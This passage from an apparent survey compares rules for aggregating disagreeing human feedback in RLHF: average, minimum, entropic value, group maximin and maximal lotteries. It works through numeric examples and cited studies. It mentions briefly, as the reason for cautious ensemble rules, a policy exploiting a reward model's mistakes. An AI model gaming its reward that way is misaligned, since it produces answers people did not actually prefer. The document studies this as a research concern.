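Q's variance is 12.96, so a variance penalty switches the choice to P when its multiplier exceeds 1.2/12.96, or about 0.093. This corresponds to b ≈ 0.185, which is a higher level of caution than the exact formula requires to reject Q. The thresholds differ because Q's scores are skewed, with a few far below the average, and variance doesn't measure skew.

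At high levels of caution, the variance rule errs in the other direction. In the last row, it gives Q a value below every score Q received. No opponent could justify such a value, because an average of scores cannot be lower than the lowest score. Hahami and colleagues show the same problem with ten reward models, eight of which score a suspect answer highly while two flag it.

They still recommend the variance rule as a default, because ensembles usually contain only three to ten models. With five models, the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%, and the later terms are even harder to estimate. Eisenstein and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found that the minimum can do worse than the average when the ensemble is small or its members make the same mistakes.

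Hahami and colleagues suggest setting b to 1/τ, where τ is the weight of the penalty that keeps the new policy close to the old one. They acknowledge that the two numbers have different roles and need not match. One clear advantage is that the ranking stays the same when the scores are rescaled. If all the scores are multiplied by 10, τ must also be multiplied by 10 to produce the same policy, so b falls to a tenth of its value. But the resulting caution may be extreme. With τ = 0.1 and scores from 0 to 10, b is 10 and Q is worth only 0.16.

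Uncertainty alone does not require caution. The paper also derives a formula with the signs reversed, by treating the probability that an answer is optimal as e^(r/τ) and averaging over the possible scores. With 1/τ = 0.2, this formula gives Q a value of 8.09, which is above its average score. The case for the cautious version therefore depends on the danger that a policy will exploit the reward model's mistakes, which honest disagreement among ten people does not create by itself.

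### Choosing answers that raters agree on

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the entropic value to disagreement between people. The language model writes several candidate answers to a prompt, and DARC selects one without retraining the model. The usual method, best-of-K, selects the candidate with the highest average score.

The basic version selects the candidate with the highest entropic value. A second version also limits the risk premium, which is the average minus the entropic value. With b = 0.1, Q's premium is 0.76, so a limit of 0.5 rules Q out. A third version, DARC-ε, considers every candidate whose entropic value is within ε of the best and selects the one with the smallest standard deviation. With ε = 0.5, it selects P, whose entropic value is 0.44 lower than Q's but whose standard deviation is zero.

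In the main human test, raters scored answers to prompts from MT-Bench, a standard set of questions for chatbots. The researchers used separate raters for selecting answers and for evaluating the selections.

| | Best-of-K | DARC-ε |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, all prompts | 7.56 | 8.08 |
| Average standard deviation between raters | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Average rating on the worst 10% of prompts | 6.73 | 7.62 |
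| Average rating, the fifth of prompts with most disagreement | 7.62 | 8.34 |
| Standard deviation between raters on those prompts | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The improvement was largest on the prompts where people disagreed most. On the fifth of prompts with the least disagreement, DARC-ε gained 0.13 points and tied in 80% of comparisons. On the fifth with the most, it gained 1.04 points, winning 51% of comparisons and losing 4%.

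The rise in the average is surprising. If best-of-K had used the true averages, no other rule could have achieved a higher average, and caution would have lowered it. Its estimates must have been misleading, and avoiding controversial answers partly corrected for that. Zou and colleagues suggest this happens because a small sample gives a poor estimate of what people think on average when raters disagree widely. The result therefore supports caution as a protection against error, but it provides less evidence about whether the method is fair to the people who disagree.

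The improvement in the worst 10% of ratings refers to prompts, so it means that the method produced fewer answers with a low average rating. A prompt does not enter this group just because two of its ten raters hated the answer. The smaller standard deviation is better evidence that fewer people strongly disliked the answers they got.

Developers rarely have several human ratings for every candidate answer. Zou and colleagues therefore propose estimating human disagreement by slightly rewording each answer and measuring how much a reward model's score changes. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, or 0.41 after they controlled for average score and length. Of the 100 prompts with the highest estimated disagreement, 64 were also among the 100 on which people disagreed most.

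With this substitute, DARC-ε reduced the spread on MT-Bench from 6.50 to 5.29 for answers by the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while the average reward fell slightly, from 4.53 to 4.46. The method was bound to do well on the spread, because it uses that measure to select answers. In this form, it also no longer measures disagreement between people directly. A reward model's score may depend heavily on wording that no human would notice, or stay stable for an answer that divides the public.

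Other methods that use the language of risk address different sources of variation. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) train a policy by making it compete against itself, with people's preferences determining which answer wins. They replace the average win rate with a cautious measure of it. Their framework can apply caution across annotators or groups, but their main analysis applies it across the opponent's possible answers. They report better safety results and no significant loss in the overall win rate. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, by Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), the variation comes from the model's own randomness. The policy may answer the same prompt in many ways, and training improves the worst fraction of those answers, as measured by CVaR. This variation could exist even if everyone agreed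 about the quality of every answer.

### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) starts from fairness. It cites Sen's account of the egalitarian rule, maximin, and applies that rule to groups of annotators.

The paper first shows what happens to a minority when developers fit a single reward model. GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted the choices of one group with 67% accuracy and the other with 70%. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than chance. The paper also proves that a group's loss has a lower bound, which rises as the group becomes smaller or its preferences more distinctive.

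Their method does not require knowing which group each annotator belongs to. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best explains their choices, refits the models and repeats. In the experiments, it sorted all the annotators correctly after four rounds. At each step of training the language model, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and improves the policy for that group.

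In one test, GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model. The MaxMin-RLHF model won 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. A model trained on a single reward, with ten times as many annotators from the first group as from the second, won 55.1% and 45.1%. Protecting the minority apparently did not hurt the majority, although the test used only 50 prompts and the smaller differences may be due to chance.

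Maximin requires reward levels that can be compared across groups, but Bradley–Terry training leaves the zero point of each group's reward model arbitrary, a problem the experiments do not reveal. As with the harsh graders, raising all of one group's scores by the same amount can change which group counts as worst off. Developers therefore have to choose a convention, such as measuring each group's gain over the original model, and that choice is partly a judgment about fairness.

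In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and minimise the loss of the group whose choices it predicts worst. After each step, they increase a group's weight according to its loss, so groups that the policy fits badly get more influence. They tested this on survey questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They treated each country's most popular reply as its preferred answer, so people who gave other replies had no influence on what counted as a good answer. The method improved the results for the worst-fitting country and narrowed the gap between countries.

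A prediction loss has a fixed zero, but it does not measure welfare. If members of a group split evenly on a question, the loss cannot fall below 0.69 even when a policy predicts the split exactly, whereas it can fall to 0.20 if 95% of them agree. A rule that gives more weight to groups with higher loss may therefore keep giving weight to a divided group whose loss cannot fall any further.

P and Q illustrate another limitation. Suppose the eight supporters of Q form one group and the two dissenters another, and the policy cannot tell which group a user belongs to. The worst group's loss is then lowest when the policy shows no preference between P and Q. The two dissenters have as much influence as the other eight, but the method has no information that they would score Q at 0, so it does not favor P. In practice, Ramesh and colleagues add the user's group to the prompt, so the model can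 give each group a different answer. The groups then compete more for the model's limited capacity than for a single answer.

The paper justifies the rule on grounds of equitable performance across groups and robustness. If nobody knows what mixture of groups will use the model, minimising the worst group's loss protects against every possible mixture. The researchers also suggest using topics, such as mathematics and physics, as the groups. The robustness argument still applies there, but the equity argument doesn't, because a topic has no claim to equal treatment. They warn that the rule may be too conservative and offer a parameter that moves it towards the average, but they leave open how to set it.

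Later papers keep the aim of fairness but change the method. *MPO* (2025) argues that MaxMin-RLHF is computationally demanding and unstable, because it needs several reward models and must balance competing objectives during training, and proposes a post-processing method instead. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) finds that MaxMin-RLHF protects a minority less well as the minority gets smaller. The reward model for a group with few comparisons is inaccurate, so training the policy to score well on it may not help that group. The paper proposes using everyone's data to learn the features that groups have in common.

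*APPA* (2026) compares the average, the minimum and an adaptive rule on questions from a global opinion survey. In one test, the minimum made groups' results fairly equal, but both the worst-off group's result and the average across groups were lower than under the adaptive rule. So a rule that aims directly at the minimum does not necessarily achieve the highest minimum, because training may follow whichever group is lowest at the moment. In another test, the adaptive rule raised the worst-off group's alignment score from 0.66–0.72 in the untrained models to 0.81–0.84.

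### Whether the justification changes the formula

Developers can apply the same formula to a spread of scores whether they want to avoid risk or inequality. But some of these methods would need a different spread, or a different amount of caution, if their justification changed from one to the other.

| Rule | What the spread consists of | Reason its authors give | Would the formula change for the other reason? |
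|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility (Aouad and colleagues) | People | Social welfare | No, it is also the risk-neutral rule |
| Low quantile (Siththaranjan and colleagues) | Any hidden context | Risk | No, if the hidden context is who the person is |
| Minimum, variance penalty or entropic value (Hahami and colleagues) | Fallible reward models | Risk | The form could stay, but with people in the spread and another way to set b |
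| Entropic value (Zou and colleagues) | Raters, or reworded answers | Risk | No for raters, yes for reworded answers |
| Lower confidence bound (Zou and colleagues) | A sample of raters | Risk | Yes, the penalty should not shrink as raters are added |
| Cautious win rate (Horwitz and colleagues) | Mainly rival answers | Risk | Yes, the spread would have to be over people |
| CVaR (Liu, Wu and colleagues) | One policy's possible answers | Risk | Yes, for the same reason |
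| Minimum over groups (Chakraborty and colleagues) | Groups | Fairness | No, it also covers not knowing a user's group |
| Worst group's loss (Ramesh and colleagues) | Groups or topics | Both | No |

*MPO*, *SharedRep-RLHF* and *APPA* belong with the group rules, and their reason is fairness too.

The lower confidence bound is the clearest case of a formula that fits only one justification. Zou and colleagues use it to explain why caution helps when there are few raters. It subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean, and the multiple is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of raters. Q's standard deviation is 3.6. If the multiple is 0.5 with ten raters, Q is worth 5.4 and P is better. With forty raters who split in the same proportions, the multiple is 0.25, Q is worth 6.3, and Q is better. The smaller penalty makes sense if the question is what people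 think on average, because forty raters provide better evidence than ten. If the objection to Q is that a fifth of people get a bad answer, the larger sample only confirms the objection. Zou and colleagues recognise the difference and treat the entropic value, whose penalty does not shrink in this way, as a measure of aversion to the disagreement itself.

How to choose b in Hahami and colleagues' formula depends on whether the concern is risk or inequality. Linking b to τ is reasonable if the aim is to stop a policy from exploiting errors, because τ already limits how far the policy can move towards them. But how much inequality a society should accept does not depend on how far a new policy may depart from an old one.

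Sometimes neither justification fits. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) takes a risk-aversion function from economics, in the same family as Atkinson's square root, and applies it to separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness before adding them. The best version changes only the harmlessness score. Above a threshold it takes a logarithm, so further improvements count for less and less, and below the threshold it doubles the penalty. Excluding ties, an automated judge found the resulting model's answers less harmful than the ordinary model's in 75% of comparisons and more helpful in 52%.

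The concave function reflects a judgment that extra helpfulness should not easily make up for serious harm. Although the function has a parameter for risk aversion, this use of it involves no gamble, since an answer has both qualities at once. It also involves no inequality between persons, because the two scores measure qualities of an answer rather than how well off two people are. The reason for the judgment may still involve people. If the user gets the help and someone else suffers the harm, adding the two scores lets one person's gain offset another's loss.

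## What changes when disagreement is treated as risk or as inequality

Language models usually pick answers partly at random, so developers can judge either each answer or the policy as a whole. Which one they judge matters even when the scores and formula stay the same. Suppose a model has two equally large groups of users and three possible answers to a prompt. Answer a is worth 10 to group 1 and 0 to group 2. Answer b is worth 0 to group 1 and 10 to group 2. Answer c is worth 4 to both.

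### Where the square root goes

If developers take the square root of each score before averaging, a and b are each worth ½√10 + ½√0 = 1.58. A policy that gives a or b with equal probability is also worth 1.58, because both answers have that value. Answer c is worth √4 = 2, so it is the best choice.

If they instead apply the square root to each group's expected score, the even mix of a and b gives both groups an expected 5 and is worth √5 ≈ 2.24. Answer c is still worth 2, so the mix is better.

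In Harsanyi's terms, a person's group is the result of an identity lottery, and the model's random draw is an outcome lottery. The policy-level rule averages over the outcome lottery before applying the square root, as Grant and colleagues' first formula does, so it equalises prospects. The answer-level rule evaluates the results of each draw, as Fleurbaey's criterion does.

| Rule | Applied to | Always a | Even mix of a and b | Always c |
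|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Either | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Square root | Answers | 1.58 | 1.58 | 2 |
| Square root | Policy | 1.58 | 2.24 | 2 |
| Minimum | Answers | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Minimum | Policy | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Entropic value, caution 0.2 | Answers | 2.83 | 2.83 | 4 |
| Average minus half the standard deviation | Answers | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, uses the policy-level minimum. It averages each group's reward over the model's answers before finding the worst-off group, so its objective favours the mix if we ignore the penalty for moving away from the old policy. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes a method by Zhong and colleagues that also works at this level, learning a separate reward for each party and then optimising one policy for all of them.

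The low quantile of Siththaranjan and colleagues, the ensemble rules that Hahami and colleagues analyse and the entropic value in DARC all apply to single answers, so they favour c if they are set to be cautious enough. The same is true of a rule in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026), which takes the voters' average utility and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation between voters. In this example, c wins once the multiple exceeds 0.2. The paper introduces the rule as a remedy for inequality but calls the result "risk-adjusted welfare".

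Researchers who study fairness in reinforcement learning disagree about whether to judge it by each outcome or by expected returns. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) compare a policy that gives two users (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability to one that always gives each user slightly less than 0.5. They choose the second because the first is unfair every time and looks fair only on average. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that only the welfare of expected returns properly guarantees fair treatment, because the welfare function is not linear. That explains why the two approaches give different results, but it doesn't settle whether fairness concerns prospects or outcomes.

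The two versions also differ in how hard they are to optimize. Fan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best policy for their objective, unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false. Efficient methods do exist for the policy-level version, at least for problems small enough to list every state.

The policy-level rule can also equalize the average results of groups while leaving individual users unequal. Suppose a thousand users in each group send the same prompt and the model makes a separate draw for each user. About half of each group gets a 10 and the other half gets a 0, so the overall split is the same as if everyone had received a. A developer who compares average results between countries or language groups may be satisfied, but the users who got a 0 had only a fair chance of a 10.

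### One user with two possible goals

Now suppose there is only one user, who is equally likely to have either of two goals. Answer a is worth 10 if the user has the first goal and 0 otherwise, and b is the reverse. The user faces an even chance of 10 or 0 whether the assistant gives a, gives b or tosses a coin between them. The figure of 2.24 for the mix is now wrong, because it was calculated as if each goal belonged to a separate person who benefits from having had a chance. A risk-neutral user should get a or b, and a user whose risk aversion is described by the square root should get c.

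Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, prove a general version of this point for answer-level rules. The value of a randomised response is the average of the values of the answers it may produce, so it can't exceed the value of the best one. They also show that a cautious assistant may hedge within a single answer. For example, an assistant that doesn't know whether the user prefers museums or cafes can include some of each in a travel itinerary. Answer c is this kind of hedge.

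Asking a clarifying question is better than any hedge, because once the assistant knows the goal, the user gets 10 in either case. For a user who goes by the average, that is 5 points more than the best guess. For the cautious user, it is 6 points more than c, their best option without asking.

Questions take effort to answer, so an assistant shouldn't ask every time it is unsure. If the wrong answer were worth 9 instead of 0, the assistant would be just as uncertain about the goal, but asking would gain only half a point on average. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore criticise methods that ask whenever confidence falls below a fixed threshold. Their agents compare the expected gain from a question with the user's effort in answering it.

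Caution can change the result of that comparison. Suppose the first goal has a 90% chance and a question takes 1.5 points from the user. Always giving a is worth 9 on average and asking is worth 8.5, so a user who goes by the average is better off without the question. With the square root, a is worth 2.85 and asking is worth 2.92, so a cautious user is better off with it. If the 90% is a share of users instead of a probability, the same calculation concerns fairness, because an assistant that never asks always fails the same tenth of its users. Park and colleagues find that assistants that maximise average utility neglect minorities in this way. When a group is small enough, the gain from identifying its members is smaller than the loss from asking everyone.

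They also tested how many questions an assistant should ask, using the preferences of 5,000 people for ten kinds of sushi. Each question revealed whether a person liked one kind, but lowered utility by 0.3 times what a correct guess added. The best number of questions was four for average utility, nine when the inequality aversion parameter ε was 5, and all ten when ε was 10. More inequality aversion doesn't always favour more questions. In their theoretical model, a question lowers utility by as much as a correct guess raises it, and the assistant may still guess every remaining preference of some very unusual user wrong. An assistant that optimises only for that user should ask nothing, since questions cannot rule this case out.

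### Separate answers and shared ones

The assistant can use the same method with two real groups. If it learns which group each user belongs to, it can give a to group 1 and b to group 2, so everyone gets 10 and a concave function has no inequality to penalise. This is the main argument for personalisation, and developers who maximise the average should accept it too, since an average of 10 is higher than 5.

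But it works only if each group receives its own answer. If the model is writing the rules of a forum or a notice for a school, everybody gets the same text. The developer can ask all the users what they want and still have to choose between a, b and c. The developer may learn that one group has more at stake, which is useful, but the conflict remains. Even an answer for one user can affect other people. For example, a personalised reply that helps someone attack a neighbour anonymously may please the user but harm the neighbour.

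### Many prompts

As with Adler and Sanchirico's gamble, repetition can even out the results. Suppose the model answers a hundred prompts, both groups get the same answer each time, and each group's scores for the possible answers never change. Always giving c leaves each group with 400 points. Tossing a coin for each prompt gives each group 500 on average, and each group has only about a 2% chance of scoring below 400.

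Taking turns is better than tossing coins, because it gives both groups exactly 500. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a couple who want to spend their evenings together, but one likes football and the other opera. The fair outcome is to spend half the time on each.

Taking turns requires memory, which many reinforcement learning policies lack because they choose actions based only on the current situation. Fan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that shops for a household whose members like different desserts. To be fair, it needs a record of who got their favourite last week. Their algorithm therefore tracks what each person has received so far, as does the one by Siddique and colleagues.

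Losses even out only if they fall on different people at different times. Fan and colleagues also imagine a delivery company whose software maximises completed deliveries but neglects the same customers every day. In our example, a policy that always gives *a* leaves one group with 1,000 points and the other with none.

A lasting guess about one user has the same effect. If an assistant assumes that a user has the first goal and always answers a, the user ends up with either 1,000 points or none. Alternating between a and b would guarantee 500, so mixing works as insurance here, though not for a single prompt. But asking one question at the start would guarantee the full 1,000. The question is no more burdensome than before, and its value grows with each prompt the reply applies to. If the user's goal changes independently from prompt to prompt, wrong guesses even out without any mixing,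 and each reply helps only once.

### Error, inconsistency and lasting disagreement

So far the scores have been correct, but real scores also vary because people make mistakes and may judge the same thing differently on different days. Suppose half of a hundred annotators give an answer a 10 and the other half give it a 0, so the variance is 25. If the developers ask everyone again and get the same ratings, the disagreement is lasting. If the second ratings are unrelated to the first, nobody consistently dislikes the answer. The covariance between the two sets of ratings measures the lasting part of the variance. With a correlation of 0.6, 15 of the 25 would be disagreement between people, and the other 10 would come from errors and changes of mind.

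Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistency in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, by comparing the 0-to-100 scores that the same annotator gave to very similar prompts. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms, although some of the PluriHarms prompts had different meanings. Among pairs with the same meaning, 16.7% had scores more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to the same request in different words.

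In PRISM, they also found 44 cases in which an annotator gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, meaning the person had no real preference to report. One person saw an assistant reply to "Hello" with an ordinary greeting three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. Because all 44 cases were already inconsistent, we can't infer from these shares how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

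Developers should respond to errors by collecting more data and, until they have it, applying a penalty that shrinks as the sample grows, as the lower confidence bound does. They may need more data about some people than others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* proposes a way to divide a budget for human feedback so that the data represent different kinds of people well. This makes the measurements fairer, but developers must still decide whose preferences prevail when people disagree.

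More annotators won't help much if a question's wording shifts everyone's judgment in the same direction. Developers then need to ask a better question, or ask the same person more than once. If a user's wishes really change, the user faces a risk every time the assistant guesses, so the assistant should be cautious or ask. There is little reason to apply a fairness penalty, because no group reliably loses.

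When disagreement lasts, developers need either separate answers or a view about what is fair, because more data will only give a more precise measure of the split. Even then, they should check that people are answering the same question. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Each can answer consistently, so asking them again would not reveal the misunderstanding.

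Removing inconsistent annotators can change the results. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgments. The scale may explain part of this relationship, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering could also remove people who are sincerely more permissive. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

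### Annotators and the people affected

Reward scores may be consistent and still come from the wrong people. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study models that choose between two options with the probabilities their reward scores imply. They assume that people's utilities are linear in known features of the options, and that the training questions resemble those the model will face in use. Under these assumptions, a model trained on pooled comparisons has the same expected effect on everyone's welfare as drawing an annotator at random for each question and following that person's choice. When developers recruit annotators, they therefore also decide how much weight each view gets.

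Suppose 80% of the annotators belong to group 1, but each group contains half the users. With the square root applied to each answer, a is now worth 0.8 × √10 = 2.53, so it beats c. The developers would then choose an answer that is worthless to half their users, even though their formula is inequality-averse. They could correct this by reweighting the annotators to match the users.

Reweighting is not enough if the annotators are judging on behalf of other people. Wojtowicz and colleagues count the annotators' own utilities as the welfare at stake, but in kidney allocation, one of the areas they study, the patients bear the consequences. A rule that makes annotators equally satisfied with an allocation may still leave some patients much worse off than others. To apply inequality aversion to the patients, developers would need to know how each allocation affects them, and the annotators'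 votes don't contain that information.

### A coin toss for language models

A language model can randomise every time it answers, without the deliberate coin toss that Diamond's hospital needed. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) propose training models to choose answers with the probabilities given by a maximal lottery. If one answer is drawn from a maximal lottery and another from any other lottery over answers, the expected number of people who prefer the first answer is at least as large as the expected number who prefer the second.

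The lottery matters most when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose Ana ranks three colours red, blue, green, Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Whichever colour a model chose, a majority would prefer another. The maximal lottery gives each colour a probability of one-third. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that an existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, approximates such lotteries.

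This resembles Diamond's coin toss, but it protects minorities only by accident. In the example of a, b and c, the two groups are the same size, so every comparison is a tie and every lottery is maximal, including one that always gives a. If group 1 gains one member, a beats both other answers and gets a probability of 1. Diamond's reason for the toss, that both sides had a claim, still applies because group 2's claim has hardly changed.

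A maximal lottery can even leave a minority worse off than ordinary training does. In another example from the same paper, three people rank blue first, red second and green last, while two rank red first, green second and blue last. The Borda count gives red 7 points and blue 6, so ordinary training favours red, which nobody ranks last. The maximal lottery always picks blue, because a majority prefers it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this an advantage of the lottery, but someone who dislikes inequality may prefer red.

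A developer who cares only about total welfare, and not about fairness, also has a reason to randomise. Suppose voters split evenly between two answers and the developer doesn't know how strongly anyone feels. One answer might produce almost all the available welfare and the other almost none. Always giving the same answer could therefore lose nearly everything, whereas tossing a coin each time guarantees at least half of the best possible average welfare. Halpern and colleagues report a general version of this result. When each annotator makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a substantially better share of the best possible average than Nash learning does. This argument for randomising treats the missing information about strength of feeling as a risk.

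Drawing an annotator at random and following that person's choice is closer to what Diamond wanted. If 51% of people belong to group 1, option a has a 51% chance of being chosen and option b has a 49% chance. But this method, which economists call random dictatorship, never picks a compromise that nobody ranks first. If c were worth 9 to both groups, everyone would prefer it to the random draw, but the method would still pick a or b. Ordinary training may also not preserve the proportions, because it can make the policy favour the highest-scoring answer much more than the reward model's probabilities imply.

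### Reasons to exaggerate

People may have a reason to misreport their scores if they know how developers combine them. Under the plain average, group 1 can double all its scores, which raises a's average to 10 while b's stays at 5. A fixed scale prevents this particular misreport.

Different cautious rules reward different kinds of misreporting. When developers apply the square root to each answer, they choose c if the groups report honestly. If group 1 claims that c is worth 0 to it, c falls to 1, below a and b. The developers then have to break a tie between a and b, and if they toss a coin, group 1 can expect 5 points instead of 4. Under the policy-level minimum, a group can gain by understating its scores. If group 2 reports half its true score for every answer, the rule compensates by giving b with a probability of two-thirds, which raises group 2's true expected score from 5 to 6.67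 and lowers group 1's to 3.33.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor a method that maximises average welfare is strategyproof, meaning that annotators can sometimes gain by misreporting under either method. In the worst case, a single annotator can reduce the result of the average-welfare method to almost nothing by claiming to care a great deal about a feature that matters to nobody.

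However, removing people's incentive to lie can reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with k annotators, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case. Random dictatorship is strategyproof because a person's report matters only if the lottery selects them, and then they do best by telling the truth. It does badly when a few people have a lot at stake and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues found no such cases in their four datasets, which cover kidneys, food donations, trolley problems and language model answers, and the losses from random dictatorship there were limited.

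Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating each annotator's preferences separately and taking the median of each component. Someone already above the median can't move it by exaggerating upwards. Under further assumptions, this makes the method approximately strategyproof, and its result approaches the best average as annotators and data increase. But the method resists false claims of great harm partly because the median ignores how far away the other values are, so it ignores true claims of great harm too. The median of the ten scores for Q would be 9 whether the two dissenters had given it a 0 or an 8.

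Paid annotators who will never use the model have little reason to lie. Lying becomes a more serious problem when developers recruit the people whom the model will affect, because they have the most to gain by exaggerating, though they also have the strongest claim to be heard.

### What the plain average has in its favour

The average is 5 for a, b and every mix of them, whether developers calculate it for each answer or for the whole policy, so they don't have to decide between equal prospects and equal results. Choosing by the average also never gives up points for caution, as the cautious answer-level rules do when they choose c. If a model answers thousands of prompts and different people lose each time, a higher average will leave nearly everyone better off.

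Averaging is also less sensitive to mistakes than taking the minimum. Suppose everyone thinks an answer deserves a 9, but each rating has a 5% chance of being an accidental 0. With ten annotators, there is a 40% chance that at least one rating is 0, which makes the minimum 0. With a hundred annotators, this is almost certain. The expected average is 8.55 in both cases. Annotators in PRISM and PluriHarms often contradicted themselves, so this is a serious objection to rules that depend on the lowest scores.

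Maximizing average utility may also require less information. Ge and colleagues prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average utility, while a rule that also considers the spread needs two comparisons from the same person. With only one comparison per person, strong disagreement can produce the same data as near-indifference. Two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, but only if developers record which comparisons came from the same person, and standard datasets often lack this information.

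This result is consistent with the finding that pooled votes can hide the true average, because Ge and colleagues assume that everyone's preferences have the same overall strength and that researchers can ask about any trade-off between features of an answer. Researchers can then learn how much someone cares about a feature from what that person would give up for it. Without those assumptions, the average is as hard to recover as before.

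The strongest objection to using the average is that it doesn't depend on who loses. Always giving answer a produces the same average as alternating between a and b, but leaves group 2 with nothing. One remedy is to maximise the average subject to a floor, as Wojtowicz and colleagues do in one version of their method. In a dataset with 2,387 annotators, they found that maximising average welfare left some people worse off than they would be under a model that chose at random. A floor removed those losses, and the average fell because of the few people it protected. In our example, a floor of 4 on each group's expected score doesn't lower the average, because an even mix of a and b satisfies it and still averages 5. If the floor applied to every answer, only c would satisfy it, and the average would fall to 4.
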